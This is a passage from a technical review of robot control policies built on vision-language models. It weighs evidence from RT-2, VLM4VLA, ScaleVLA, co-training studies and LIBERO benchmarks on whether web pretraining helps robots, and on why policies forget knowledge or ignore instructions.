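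|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | From scratch | 0%, 10% | 46%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 9% |
| 5 billion | Fine-tuned | 24%, 38% | 79%, 50% | 36%, 23% | 42% |
| 5 billion | Co-trained | 60%, 38% | 67%, 29% | 44%, 24% | 44% |
| 55 billion | Fine-tuned | 60%, 62% | 75%, 38% | 57%, 19% | 52% |
| 55 billion | Co-trained | 70%, 62% | 96%, 48% | 63%, 35% | 63% |

(The last row is the same policy as in the earlier table. Its six scores average 62.3%, which the paper gives as 62% in one place and 63% in another.)

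The increase from 9% to 42% is measured against a very weak baseline. RT-1 scored 32% with the same robot data and less than a hundredth as many parameters. Some of the 33-point gain may therefore come from pretraining making a large network trainable at all, rather than from anything in particular the network learned about the world.

The fine-tuned 5-billion-parameter model scored only 10 points higher than RT-1. That gap probably understates the contribution of web data, because RT-1 also benefited from ImageNet pretraining. The team did not report testing a sensibly sized network with no pretraining, which would probably score below RT-1's 32%.

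The evidence for co-training is weaker. At 5 billion parameters, it raised the average by two points, all of it from the easier new objects. The co-trained model did worse than the fine-tuned one on both kinds of new background. Without the easier objects, fine-tuning leads by 45% to 40%. At 55 billion parameters, co-training was at least as good as fine-tuning in all six test conditions and gained about 10 points on average. Brohan and colleagues think co-training works by preventing forgetting. If so, the gain could be larger at this size because a larger network has more to forget.

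The results are also uncertain because the team ran each of these instructions only one to five times. The scores for the harder new objects are all consistent with 21 trials, or one per instruction. Those for the easier backgrounds are consistent with 24, so the drop from 79% to 67% would be a difference of three trials. If each of the six scores came from 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two averages would be about plus or minus 10 points. The effect of co-training would then be indistinguishable from zero in the smaller model and borderline in the larger one, but the 33-point gain from pretraining would still be well outside the range of chance.

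Among the co-trained models, increasing the size from 5 billion to 55 billion parameters also raised the average from 44% to 63%. A larger VLM usually has both more knowledge and more capacity, and we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed, though later tests of backbone quality have tried to separate them.

The instructions about celebrities and logos are better evidence that knowledge itself carried over. A policy trained only on robot data can't identify Tom Cruise if his name and face aren't in that data. The RT-2 paper does not report these tests for the models without co-training, so it is unclear how much of this knowledge would survive fine-tuning on robot data alone.

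### Planning in words

Language models often do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. One RT-2 variant applies this idea to robot control by writing a short plan before each action. Brohan and colleagues built it from the PaLM-E version of RT-2 by adding a description of each action's purpose to the training data.

The RT-2 paper reports that the model chose a rock when asked what might be useful for hammering a nail, and an energy drink for someone who was tired. It could also turn a vague request, such as moving all the green objects together, into a specific one about a green can and a green bag of chips.

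The examples show that one network can produce both a sensible plan and the movements to begin carrying it out. The paper gives no success rates for this variant and doesn't compare it with the same policy without plans, so it is unclear whether writing the plan was necessary.

In the hammer example, the pictures in DeepMind's announcement show the robot picking up the rock, but not hammering anything. RT-2 probably learned from the web that a rock can serve as a hammer, and it learned to pick up small objects from the demonstrations, which included no hammering.

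### Movements missing from the robot data

Brohan and colleagues are explicit that web data did not give the robot any new motions. It could use the skills from its demonstrations in new situations, but it could not add to them. They list four things that RT-2 did poorly:

- grasping an object by a particular part, such as the handle
- motions absent from the robot data, such as wiping with a towel or using a tool
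- dexterous or precise motions, such as folding a towel
- reasoning that involves several indirect steps.

Only the last of these mainly involves reasoning. The RT-2 paper attributes the lack of new motions to too little variety in the demonstrated skills, and suggests that videos of people could be another source of new skills. A later version, RT-2-X, was also trained on recordings from other robots.

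A smaller version of RT-2, with 3 billion parameters, controlled a robot that pushes blocks around a table. In simulation, it succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 74% for RT-1. Web pretraining may not explain the whole difference, because the model also trained on extra exercises using recordings of the same task, such as predicting whether an attempt had succeeded. On a real table, it could push a ketchup bottle to a blue cube even though its training data contained no such bottle.

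RT-2 moved to the correct object when pushing a pen and a banana, but it failed to control either one. The pen rolled off the table, and RT-2 touched the banana far from its centre of mass. It had learned to push from a small set of blocks, which behave quite differently. Plenty of text on the web mentions that pens roll, but a robot can't learn from that where to touch one or how fast to push.

Later the same year, *RT-Trajectory* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, tested RT-2 on seven skills that were not in its demonstrations, including folding a towel, pushing a swivel chair and picking up an object from a chair. The researchers retrained RT-2 and RT-1 on about 73,000 demonstrations and ran 64 trials with each. RT-2 succeeded in 11% of trials and RT-1 in 17%. RT-2's large advantage had disappeared, although the difference of about four trials is too small to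 show that the VLM did any harm.

Neither policy ever folded the towel. RT-2 did better than RT-1 on only one of the seven skills, placing fruit into unfamiliar containers, where it succeeded in 33% of trials and RT-1 in none. Of the seven, this skill probably depended most on recognising new objects and least on moving in new ways.

Another policy, trained on the same demonstrations with almost the same network as RT-1, received a drawing instead of a written instruction. A line over the camera image showed the gripper's intended path, colours indicated timing and height, and circles marked where the gripper should close or open. This policy succeeded in 67% of trials overall and 75% of those with the towel, although there were only four towel scenes.

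The small network had no VLM, so the demonstrations must have contained much of what the arm needed for these tasks. Gu and colleagues conclude that policies guided by language have trouble with unfamiliar instructions even when the training data includes suitable motions. RT-2's backbone was probably trained on many descriptions of folding, but nothing in its training connected the word "fold" to a path for the gripper.

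The comparison favours the drawings because a person chose each path, often after trying several with another copy of the policy and keeping the first that worked. That person had already solved much of the problem that RT-1 and RT-2 had to solve from a short instruction.

It is also hard to say exactly which motions were new. The researchers searched the demonstrations for the most similar paths and found that putting fruit into a tall bowl could closely resemble moving one object near another. Other skills had no close match. Even a similar path could differ by a few centimetres in the height at which the gripper closed, enough to miss the object.

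## Does a more capable vision-language model make a better robot?

RT-2 improved with a larger backbone, but it was unclear whether extra knowledge or extra capacity caused the improvement. Later teams compared backbones and training data in more controlled ways, and they agree that starting from a VLM is far better than starting from random weights. Among VLMs, however, a higher score on question-answering tests often doesn't mean better robot control. Web data mostly helps robots with unfamiliar objects and instructions, and there is less evidence that it makes their movements more precise.

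### Nine models with the same action head

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared nine VLM backbones by turning each into a robot policy in the same way. They gave each model one extra input token to gather information about the next movement, and a small network to convert that token's final state into an action chunk. These additions made up less than 1% of the parameters, so differences between the policies should come mainly from the VLMs. The policies received one camera image and the instruction, but not the robot's joint positions. The team trained them by regression because success rates with flow matching could vary by up to 20 points between repeated runs.

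The team used three simulators and no physical robots:

- In Calvin, a policy trains in three scenes and then attempts chains of five tasks in a fourth scene with different colours. The score is the average number of tasks it completes in a row.
- In SimplerEnv, a policy learns from recordings of a real robot arm and then attempts four simulated tasks, such as picking up a carrot or stacking a cube.
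- Libero-10 consists of ten longer tasks on a simulated table.

| Backbone | Parameters | Calvin | SimplerEnv | Libero-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 billion | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3.8 billion | 3.86 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
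| Qwen3-VL | 4.4 billion | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8.3 billion | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Pretraining made a large difference. Three of these networks scored between 3.5 and 4.1 tasks on Calvin with pretraining, but only 1.1 to 1.8 when trained from random weights. On SimplerEnv, they succeeded in 47% to 55% of trials with pretraining and at most 18% without it. As with RT-2, part of this gap may exist because robot datasets are too small to train such large networks from scratch.

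The choice of VLM had a less predictable effect. The team compared each model's robot scores with its general ability, measured mainly by standard tests of answering questions about images. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero-10. With only nine models, the two negative values are compatible with no relationship. The measure of ability is also rough. For the Qwen models it is an average of 18 tests, while for Kosmos-2 it is a single test score, which the researchers adjusted downwards.

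Even on Calvin, the correlation mostly reflects the gap between the Qwen models and the rest. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model scored highest. The largest has 31 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it isn't a very strong test of size.

Kosmos-2 came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv, but its first place depends on one task, stacking a cube. It succeeded in 7 of 24 trials, while PaliGemma 1 succeeded once and the other seven models never did. On the other three tasks alone, Kosmos-2 would have come fifth. Its developers trained it to link phrases to locations in a picture, which may have helped with stacking. The rankings are also uncertain. Each model had 96 trials on SimplerEnv, so its success rate is accurate to within about 10 points, and the team reported only the best of several saved versions of each policy.

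The simple action head does not seem to have lowered the models' scores much. PaliGemma 1 scored the same on Calvin and 5 points higher on SimplerEnv when it used π0's action expert instead.

Extra training in skills more relevant to robots did not raise Calvin scores either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested seven versions of Qwen2.5-VL with extra training in skills such as pointing at locations, judging distances and predicting depth, and all seven scored slightly below the original models, by 0.01 to 0.18 tasks. One version learned from 667,000 questions about real robot recordings. Its score on that dataset's own test rose by 60%, but its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 3.76.

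### What the visual features lack

A VLM contains a vision encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers called features, and a language model, which processes those features together with the text. The team froze the vision encoder in three models, keeping its weights fixed while the rest of the network learned from robot data. Success on SimplerEnv fell by 24 points for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL, 21 for the larger one and 42 for PaliGemma 1. PaliGemma 1 scored 13%, slightly below the same network trained from scratch. Freezing the numbers that represent individual words changed the results by 3 points at most.

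The larger Qwen2.5-VL still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters with its encoder frozen, but it performed much worse than the fully trained smaller model. The language model apparently couldn't make up for what the visual features lacked. Increasing the image size from 224 to 768 pixels on each side made the models with frozen encoders slightly worse.

One possible reason is that simulated scenes look different from the photographs in web data. Another is that describing a picture requires different features from controlling an arm. A caption such as "a carrot beside a plate" stays true when the carrot moves by a centimetre or turns slightly, so learning to write captions does little to preserve the carrot's exact position and angle, which a robot needs to grasp it.

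To distinguish between these explanations, the team first trained Qwen3-VL to predict robot actions from real camera images, using FAST tokens. They then turned it into a policy as before and tested it on SimplerEnv.

| Parts trained on actions first | Encoder frozen afterwards | Encoder trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Language model only | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Language model and vision encoder | 45.7% | 59.4% |

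Teaching the encoder about actions recovered 18 points, even though it had seen only real images and the test was in simulation. Adapting to simulated images therefore cannot be the main reason the encoder needs more training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that features suited to understanding images are not detailed enough for control.

This is plausible, but the encoder learned from the same recordings that later trained the policy, so it also became familiar with that robot, its camera angle and the objects on the table. A cleaner comparison would train the encoder on the same pictures with questions instead of actions. One of the seven Qwen2.5-VL versions came close to this. It learned to answer questions about distances and sizes in robot images, and its performance on Calvin did not improve. But the team did not freeze that version's encoder afterwards, so the two results are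 hard to compare directly.

### A backbone with 552 billion parameters

The weak relationship between ability and control might not hold for much larger models. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu et al., November 2026) connected VLMs with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters to the same action head and trained only the head. The table compares the largest VLM, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with three sizes of Cosmos-Reason2, a VLM that Nvidia uses for robots.

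| Test | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-Goal, 5 demonstrations per task | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| Libero-Goal, 50 demonstrations per task | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Libero-Long, 5 demonstrations per task | 24.0% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 62.2% |
| Libero-Long, 50 demonstrations per task | 82.4% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 86.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO (changed objects or surroundings) | 23.3% | 31.3% | 30.1% | 45.1% |

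The largest backbone helped most when demonstrations were scarce or something in the scene had changed. With 50 demonstrations per task, it had little or no advantage over the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. Gains were uneven between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, which fits the results of *VLM4VLA*. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, for example, the smaller backbones all succeeded in 22% to 26% of trials after 30 demonstrations per task, and the largest succeeded in 31%.

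Yu and colleagues also tested precision on a real two-armed robot. One arm picked up a phone charger and handed it to the other, which had to plug it into a power strip. The policy with the largest backbone succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and the one with the 2-billion-parameter backbone succeeded in 4. All the failures happened while the robot was inserting the plug. When both policies succeeded, the one with the larger backbone inserted the plug faster, in 58 seconds compared with 86.

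This is the best evidence so far that a stronger VLM can improve fine movements, but it is still quite weak. Each policy had only ten trials, and a third policy did nearly as well as the one with the largest backbone. Its backbone was much smaller but came from π0.5, so it had already learned from a large amount of robot data, which the largest had not. Including 15 harder trials in which the charger or power strip was out of place, the policies succeeded in 17 of 25 trials with the largest backbone, 15 with π0.5's and 9 with the smallest.

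The largest model also comes from a different developer than the smaller ones and was trained on different data. In the team's speed tests, it received 568 tokens per observation, while the smaller models received 212. If the extra tokens carry finer visual detail, they could explain part of the improvement with the plug.

Yu and colleagues froze the whole backbone, which might seem strange after *VLM4VLA*, but they used a much larger action head. It has access to the features of each part of the image separately and also receives the robot's joint positions, whereas in *VLM4VLA* everything had to pass through one token. A large trainable head may be able to extract details that a small one misses. The main comparison used only frozen backbones, so it doesn't show how much better they would have done with further training.

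Another test on real robots gave a less encouraging result for larger backbones. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared policies built on PaliGemma 2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, which had 3.5, 5 and 8.5 billion total parameters respectively. The largest did best at picking fruit, with 92% success, though the smallest reached 88%. Only the smallest folded a shirt, in 30% of trials. The team used this comparison to choose a backbone and warns that it isn't a controlled study of size, because the policies also differed in image resolution. Each task typically had 10 to 20 trials, so the shirt result could represent as few as three successes.

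### Adding web data during robot training

A better backbone can give a robot more knowledge, and so can co-training. In the largest controlled study of co-training, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) at the Toyota Research Institute trained 89 policies and ran 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials.

All the policies started from PaliGemma 2, so the comparisons don't measure what its pretraining contributed. The baseline then learned only from 523 hours of robot recordings. The others also learned from one or more extra sources, including pictures with questions about objects and positions, written descriptions of the robot's movements, recordings from other robots, and videos of people.

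Training on pictures and text made the policies better at unseen tasks, at coping with changed lighting and textures, and at following instructions. Recordings from other robots and descriptions of robot movements and human videos had similar benefits. No data source made a statistically significant difference on the 13 familiar simulated tasks.

The unseen tasks used familiar objects in new ways, such as putting only the red food into a container. A policy that combined all the useful sources succeeded in 72.6% of these trials. Lin and colleagues call this a 36.4% improvement over the baseline. The baseline's success rate would be about 36% if they mean percentage points, or 53% if they mean a relative gain. With 400 trials per policy, even the smaller gap is much too large to be explained by chance.

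On a real two-armed robot, the same policy averaged 69.4% progress on tests of following language instructions. Some instructions described objects indirectly, such as "writing tools" for pens, and others named objects missing from the robot data. According to an extended version of *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, the robot earned credit for reaching within 10 cm of the right object, grasping it, carrying it to within 10 cm of its destination, and putting it in place. Two of these four steps therefore mainly required moving to the right place, with a generous margin.

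The team also extracted the backbones and tested them on questions about pictures. On one test, the original model scored 32 out of 100, the baseline scored almost zero after robot training, and a policy co-trained on pictures and text scored 58. Policies co-trained on descriptions of robot movements also scored close to zero, but still generalised better than the baseline. As in *VLM4VLA*, question-answering scores did not reliably predict robot performance.

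The Toyota team also tested in simulation whether writing before acting helps, a comparison the RT-2 paper lacks. Policies that wrote a description of the next movement before acting did no better, and sometimes did worse, than policies that trained on those descriptions but did not write them before acting. The tasks had clear, immediate goals, so writing might still help with problems that need several steps of reasoning.

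The π0.5 paper also tested what web data contributed by removing it from co-training while keeping the web-pretrained backbone. This made no statistically significant difference on household tasks in mock homes, whereas removing recordings from other robots clearly reduced performance. But without web data in co-training, the policy was significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of objects and at choosing the next subtask.

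### Separating recognition from execution

*How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GrinningFace, a test that measures recognition and execution separately. A simulated arm has to pick up a cube and put it on one of three cards, each printed with a different emoji. Emojis are common on the web but rare in robot data. The movement is easy and the same for every card, so a robot that picks the wrong card has failed at recognition.

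The test counts an execution as successful if the cube lands on any of the cards. The overall success rate is then

overall success = execution success × recognition success

where recognition success is the share of successful executions that ended on the correct card. Random choice would give 33%.

The baseline was similar to π0. It was trained on 913,000 recordings of various robots and then on 500 demonstrations of the emoji task. When tested on emojis that were not in those demonstrations, it executed the movement in 93.6% of trials but chose the right card in only 45.2% of these. Its original VLM could identify 89% of the same emojis in a separate test, so the robot did not use most of that knowledge when choosing a card.

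The result was even clearer in a simpler test on a real robot, which only had to touch the right card. The baseline and co-trained models both reached a card in all 30 trials, but the baseline chose the right one in 11, about as often as guessing, while the co-trained model did so in 26. The improvement therefore came entirely from recognition.

The improvement from co-training, however, came from pictures of printed emojis on the same kind of table as in the test. Ordinary emoji pictures with the question "what's in the image" did not help in simulation. Co-training on the table pictures was close to practicing the task itself, so general web data would probably help less.

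### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. SimplerEnv has only four tasks, with plain instructions. Once a model can find a carrot and a spoon, knowing more about the world is unlikely to help it pick them up. The Toyota team's familiar tasks and the household tasks for π0.5 also left little room for extra web knowledge to help. It helped when the robot had to interpret a new instruction or recognise a new object. Calvin falls in between because it tests familiar kinds of tasks in a scene with new colours. It was the only simulator in *VLM4VLA* where stronger VLMs did better.

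Differences between the models also matter. The Toyota team's successful picture-and-text data included RoboPoint, a dataset for learning to point at locations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained on the same dataset and found no benefit on Calvin. They started with Qwen2.5-VL, which already had extensive training in answering questions, while the Toyota team started with a version of PaliGemma 2 that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The pointing data may have had more to add to PaliGemma 2. *VLM4VLA* also used mostly small models and no physical robots, so its results don't rule out the larger gains that Yu and colleagues found.

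Training for precise control can reduce generalisation. Predicting FAST tokens gave the vision encoder in *VLM4VLA* features useful for movement, but when Lin and colleagues added FAST tokens to co-training, performance on unseen tasks fell. They suggest that the tokens pushed the backbone towards reproducing exact movements instead of learning more general features. More robot data reduced the problem, so the conflict may not be permanent.

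The Toyota team did find that co-training could help with precision. Their combined policy averaged 90.2% progress on packing a bag, adding ingredients to a soup and storing dishes, after 200 demonstrations of each. It reliably screwed caps onto bottles and grasped transparent cups, which policies without co-training often failed to do. But it had also learned from 1,150 hours of recordings from other robots, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those recordings from that of the pictures and text.

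## Why do robot policies lose or ignore what the model knew?

In the emoji test, a VLM could identify 89% of the emojis, but the robot policy built on it chose the right card only 45% of the time. Robot training may have erased the network's knowledge of emojis, or that knowledge may have remained without affecting where the arm moved. These two problems need different remedies, because protecting the backbone's weights can prevent forgetting but doesn't train a policy to use its instructions.

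### Forgetting during robot training

Catastrophic forgetting means that a network loses earlier abilities while it trains on new data. Training changes whichever weights reduce the error on the current examples, and robot data contains no penalty for getting worse at reading charts. According to *StarVLA* (2026), a VLM that trains only on robot actions tends to forget within thousands of steps, a small part of a typical training run. (Forgetting earlier robot tasks while learning new ones is a separate problem, and *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) suggests that it is a milder one.)

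In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues gave 12 question-answering tests to several VLAs and the VLMs they were built on. OpenVLA, which was fine-tuned only on robot data, scored zero on ten of them. One of the ten was AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams, on which its original VLM scored 54.6%. Guessing would have scored above zero, so OpenVLA had presumably stopped giving valid answers. These tests can't show whether it had lost the facts or only the ability to put them into words.

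The action expert is one likely cause of forgetting. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how a small change to that weight would affect the error. Gradients from the expert's errors pass back into the backbone. Because the expert starts with random weights, these gradients are mostly noise at first, but they still change the backbone. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, suspect that this is why π0 often ignores instructions. When they told it to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead.

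Training a model to output movements in an unfamiliar form may also make it lose knowledge. Before any robot training, the VLM Gemma 3 gave a much higher probability to movements written in ordinary language than to the same movements written in rarely used tokens. Hancock and colleagues argue that the need to teach a model these unfamiliar outputs leads developers to retrain the whole network, which overwrites more of what it knew.

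### Knowledge that doesn't reach the arm

Hancock and colleagues also trained two policies from Gemma 3 using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. Both policies output a plan in words, then the movements as numbers. One used ordinary digits, while the other replaced the ten digits with ten rarely used tokens. Both scored 74% on AI2D, compared with 78.5% for the original VLM, so neither had lost much of the VLM's knowledge.

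The team then asked each robot to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character who did not appear in the robot data. The policy with ordinary digits succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, and the one with rare tokens succeeded in 30%. Both had kept their general knowledge, but it seems to have influenced the second policy's movements less. The second policy did worse on all the tasks, including those that needed no outside knowledge, so weaker motor control may explain part of the gap.

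A policy can also learn to ignore its instructions because the pictures already show which task to do. A demonstration contains hundreds of pictures and movements but usually only one instruction. Suppose a dataset has 100 demonstrations from one kitchen, each with 200 pictures. The operator opens a drawer in 90 demonstrations and picks up a cup in the other 10. In the first 10 pictures of each demonstration, the arm has hardly moved, so the task could be either one. The later pictures show whether the gripper is heading for the drawer or the cup.

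A policy that ignores the words does best by giving the drawer a probability of 90% in those early pictures. Compared with a policy that uses the instruction, its extra loss on each of them is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The other 190 pictures add no extra loss, so the average is 0.47 × 10/200, or about 0.02 bits per picture. Ignoring the words therefore barely raises the training loss, but when someone asks this robot for the cup, it opens the drawer nine times out of ten.

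Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, derive a general limit. If H is the average uncertainty about something, then

H(a | o) − H(a | o, l) ≤ H(l | o)

The left side measures how much the instruction l helps predict the action a when the policy already has the observation o. It can't exceed the uncertainty about l that remains after seeing o. That uncertainty is small in most robot datasets, since a recording that shows a drawer is probably about opening or closing it.

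When the image nearly determines the instruction, a policy can ignore the instruction with little increase in training loss, although training doesn't necessarily produce such a policy. Demonstrating many different tasks in the same scene may help, because the policy can then no longer infer the instruction from the image.

Xu and colleagues think the shortcut also worsens forgetting, because an expert that relies on visual cues sends gradients into the backbone that favour those cues at the expense of language.

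### High scores on LIBERO

A policy can appear to work well on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, while ignoring its instructions. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each task. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 582 papers and found that several recent models score above 98%. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny differences in where the objects start.

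In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made almost the same movement. When they swapped the bottle for a can of soup, it picked up the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty space. These are single examples, but success rates also collapsed when they moved objects or changed the task.

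The table compares three models on the original LIBERO and two altered versions. Fan, Diao and colleagues released one of the models, NEO-VLA, in November 2026 (*From Pixels to Actions*). The last three columns are parts of LIBERO-PRO. The scores come from Fan and colleagues, except for π0's score on the original LIBERO, which Xu and colleagues list.

| Model | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Reworded instruction | Objects moved | Different task |
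|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 84.4% | 95.8% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| NEO-VLA | 97.4% | 89.7% | 98.0% | 3.0% | 6.3% |

A policy that ignored the words would score just as high with reworded instructions, so those high scores don't show that a policy understands language. In the last column, the instruction names a different object in the same scene, so repeating the trained movement fails.

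LIBERO-Plus tests policies under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, lighting and robot starting positions. Scores have risen quickly, from 69.6% for a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) to 87.8% in *ΔWAM* (2026), which also reports 98.2% on the original tasks. But Xu and colleagues point out that LIBERO-Plus never changes what the robot is supposed to do. A policy can therefore score well by coping with unfamiliar images, without making much use of its instructions.

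These failures could also be physical, with the robot understanding the new task but being unable to carry it out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correcting Where, Preserving How* with 16 altered LIBERO tasks, each changing one element of a familiar task, such as the target object or its destination. Success rates fell from 94% to 39% for π0.5 and from 95% to 13% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7.

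The researchers then added software that moved the gripper close to the correct object before handing control back to the policy. This raised success on the altered tasks by up to 57 percentage points, so the policies could often still manipulate the objects but had gone to the wrong place. Part of the gain came from the software itself, which had access to the objects' positions and also limited the policy's movements after the handover.

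LIBERO has few scenes and uses the same instructions throughout, which makes shortcuts unusually easy. Policies with more varied training may depend less on shortcuts. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on instructions that go against the usual patterns in its training data.

### Blocking gradients from the action expert

Freezing the backbone prevents forgetting, but Driess and colleagues found that a policy with a frozen backbone scored 0% at folding shirts. Frozen vision encoders also performed poorly in *VLM4VLA*. Frozen backbones worked better with the much larger action head used by Yu and colleagues, so how well freezing works may depend on the policy's design.

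Their alternative, knowledge insulation, lets the action expert read the backbone's features but stops the expert's gradients from changing the backbone. As in π0.5, the backbone learns about movement by predicting FAST tokens and also trains on pictures and text. Here, though, the expert trains alongside it from the start.

When clearing a table, the insulated policy followed instructions better than π0, which needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. A policy that used only FAST tokens also followed instructions well but took twice as long to finish the job. Knowledge insulation adds about 20% to the computation for each training step, but this is small compared with the reduction in steps. The advantage was less clear on a set of tabletop tasks with another robot, where the insulated policy scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of error of 0.09.

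Blocking gradients also matters less if the training data includes pictures and text. A policy trained on that data without blocking followed instructions well on some tasks, which suggests that the two methods partly protect against the same damage.

Driess and colleagues write that their policy's ability to follow language is "still far from perfect", probably because of correlations in the training data. We would expect this from the drawer example. Insulation preserves the backbone's understanding of the word "cup", but the expert can still predict nearly every movement without it. Xu and colleagues list π0.5 as a model with knowledge insulation, and it almost never succeeded on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks.

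### Pretraining the action expert

APT (action expert pretraining) tries to make the expert less dependent on shortcuts by training it in two stages. In the first, the VLM is frozen and the expert practices predicting movements from pictures without instructions, so it learns which movements are plausible in a scene. The second stage adds the instructions, along with new layers in the expert to process them, and trains the whole policy.

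Xu and colleagues base this on Bayes' rule:

π(a | o, l) ∝ p(a | o) · p(l | o, a)

The first factor is how plausible a movement is given the picture, and the second is how well the instruction fits that movement. In the kitchen example, the first stage would give a 90% probability to reaching for the drawer and 10% to reaching for the cup. Suppose the instruction "pick up the cup" is 50 times as likely to accompany a reach for the cup as a reach for the drawer. The odds in favour of the cup are then 0.1 × 50 to 0.9, which is a probability of about 85%. The second stage should teach the network to behave roughly as if it calculated the two factors separately, although it never does.

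The argument for the method is that the first stage already learns everything it can from the images, so after that only the instructions can reduce the loss further. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same is true of a policy that has learned the shortcut in ordinary training. The new layers may also make the instructions easier to use.

The team compared different ways of training the same design on a simulated task in which the robot had to pick up one of four objects and put it in a container. π0.5 is included for comparison.

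| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Gradients blocked | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Expert pretrained, gradients blocked | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Expert pretrained, backbone also trained | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |
| π0.5 | 84% | 70% | 86% | 50% |

Pretraining the expert helped in every condition, but blocking gradients alone gave mixed results. The comparison isn't quite a fair test of knowledge insulation, because the versions with blocked gradients appear to have left the backbone unchanged, while Driess and colleagues also train the backbone to predict movements as tokens.

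On a real robot, with 30 demonstrations per task, APT and π0.5 did about equally well with familiar objects. When the objects, containers and surroundings were all new, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16. The gap was even larger when one instruction described two familiar tasks. APT usually moved on to the second task, while π0.5 tended to continue with the first and put everything into the storage box. The two policies also represented movements differently, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

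APT still failed most of the LIBERO-PRO tests with moved objects or changed tasks. Its best version averaged 27% success, compared with 11% for π0.5. APT also has no explicit memory for tracking long tasks, and the researchers tested it only on tabletops.

### Describing movements in words

Hancock and colleagues trained a policy to write both its plans and the numbers for its actions as ordinary text. The policy kept over 85% of its VLM's question-answering performance, but it typically took 6.1 seconds to generate a set of actions, which is too slow for most practical work. It also could not rotate the gripper and relied on a separate Gemini model to judge whether each subtask was complete.

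*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) removed the delay by using words only during training. It converts each recorded action chunk into a phrase such as "move forward 3cm, tilt forward 30 degrees", which the backbone learns to predict. A separate action expert produces the movements and can control the robot at 25 Hz. LAP also blocks the expert's gradients, as knowledge insulation does, but trains the backbone on phrases instead of FAST tokens.

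LAP succeeded in over half of its trials on average on three robot arms that were absent from its training data, about twice the rate of the best comparison policy. Each arm performed two tasks, with 20 trials per task. Existing VLAs, including π0.5, hardly ever succeeded on these arms without further training. One comparison policy had the same architecture and data as LAP but used FAST tokens instead of phrases, so LAP's advantage over that policy should come from the phrases.

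The tests show that describing movements in ordinary language helps movement skills transfer between robots. A likely reason is that "move forward 3cm" means the same thing on any arm, while the commands that produce the movement may differ. But the tests varied the robot and not the difficulty of the instructions, so they are only indirect evidence that the policy keeps more of the model's web knowledge.

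The phrases also leave out detail, because each one describes only the total movement over a chunk, rounded to whole centimetres and degrees. A straight path and a curved path to the same point get the same description, so the expert has to learn the difference from robot data. Zha and colleagues have not yet tested two-armed robots or tasks that need very fast or precise movements.

### Continuing to train on pictures and text

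Co-training counters forgetting because the network keeps training on its old tasks. The most striking evidence comes from NEO-VLA. Most VLAs first pass images through a separate vision encoder, but NEO-VLA processes small image patches and words together in one 2-billion-parameter network.

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the network in two ways, either on robot actions alone or on actions mixed with general questions about images. They tested both policies on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. According to *JEPA-WAM* (2026), policies in this benchmark learn only from tidy scenes and then attempt the same tasks with changed scenes and object arrangements.

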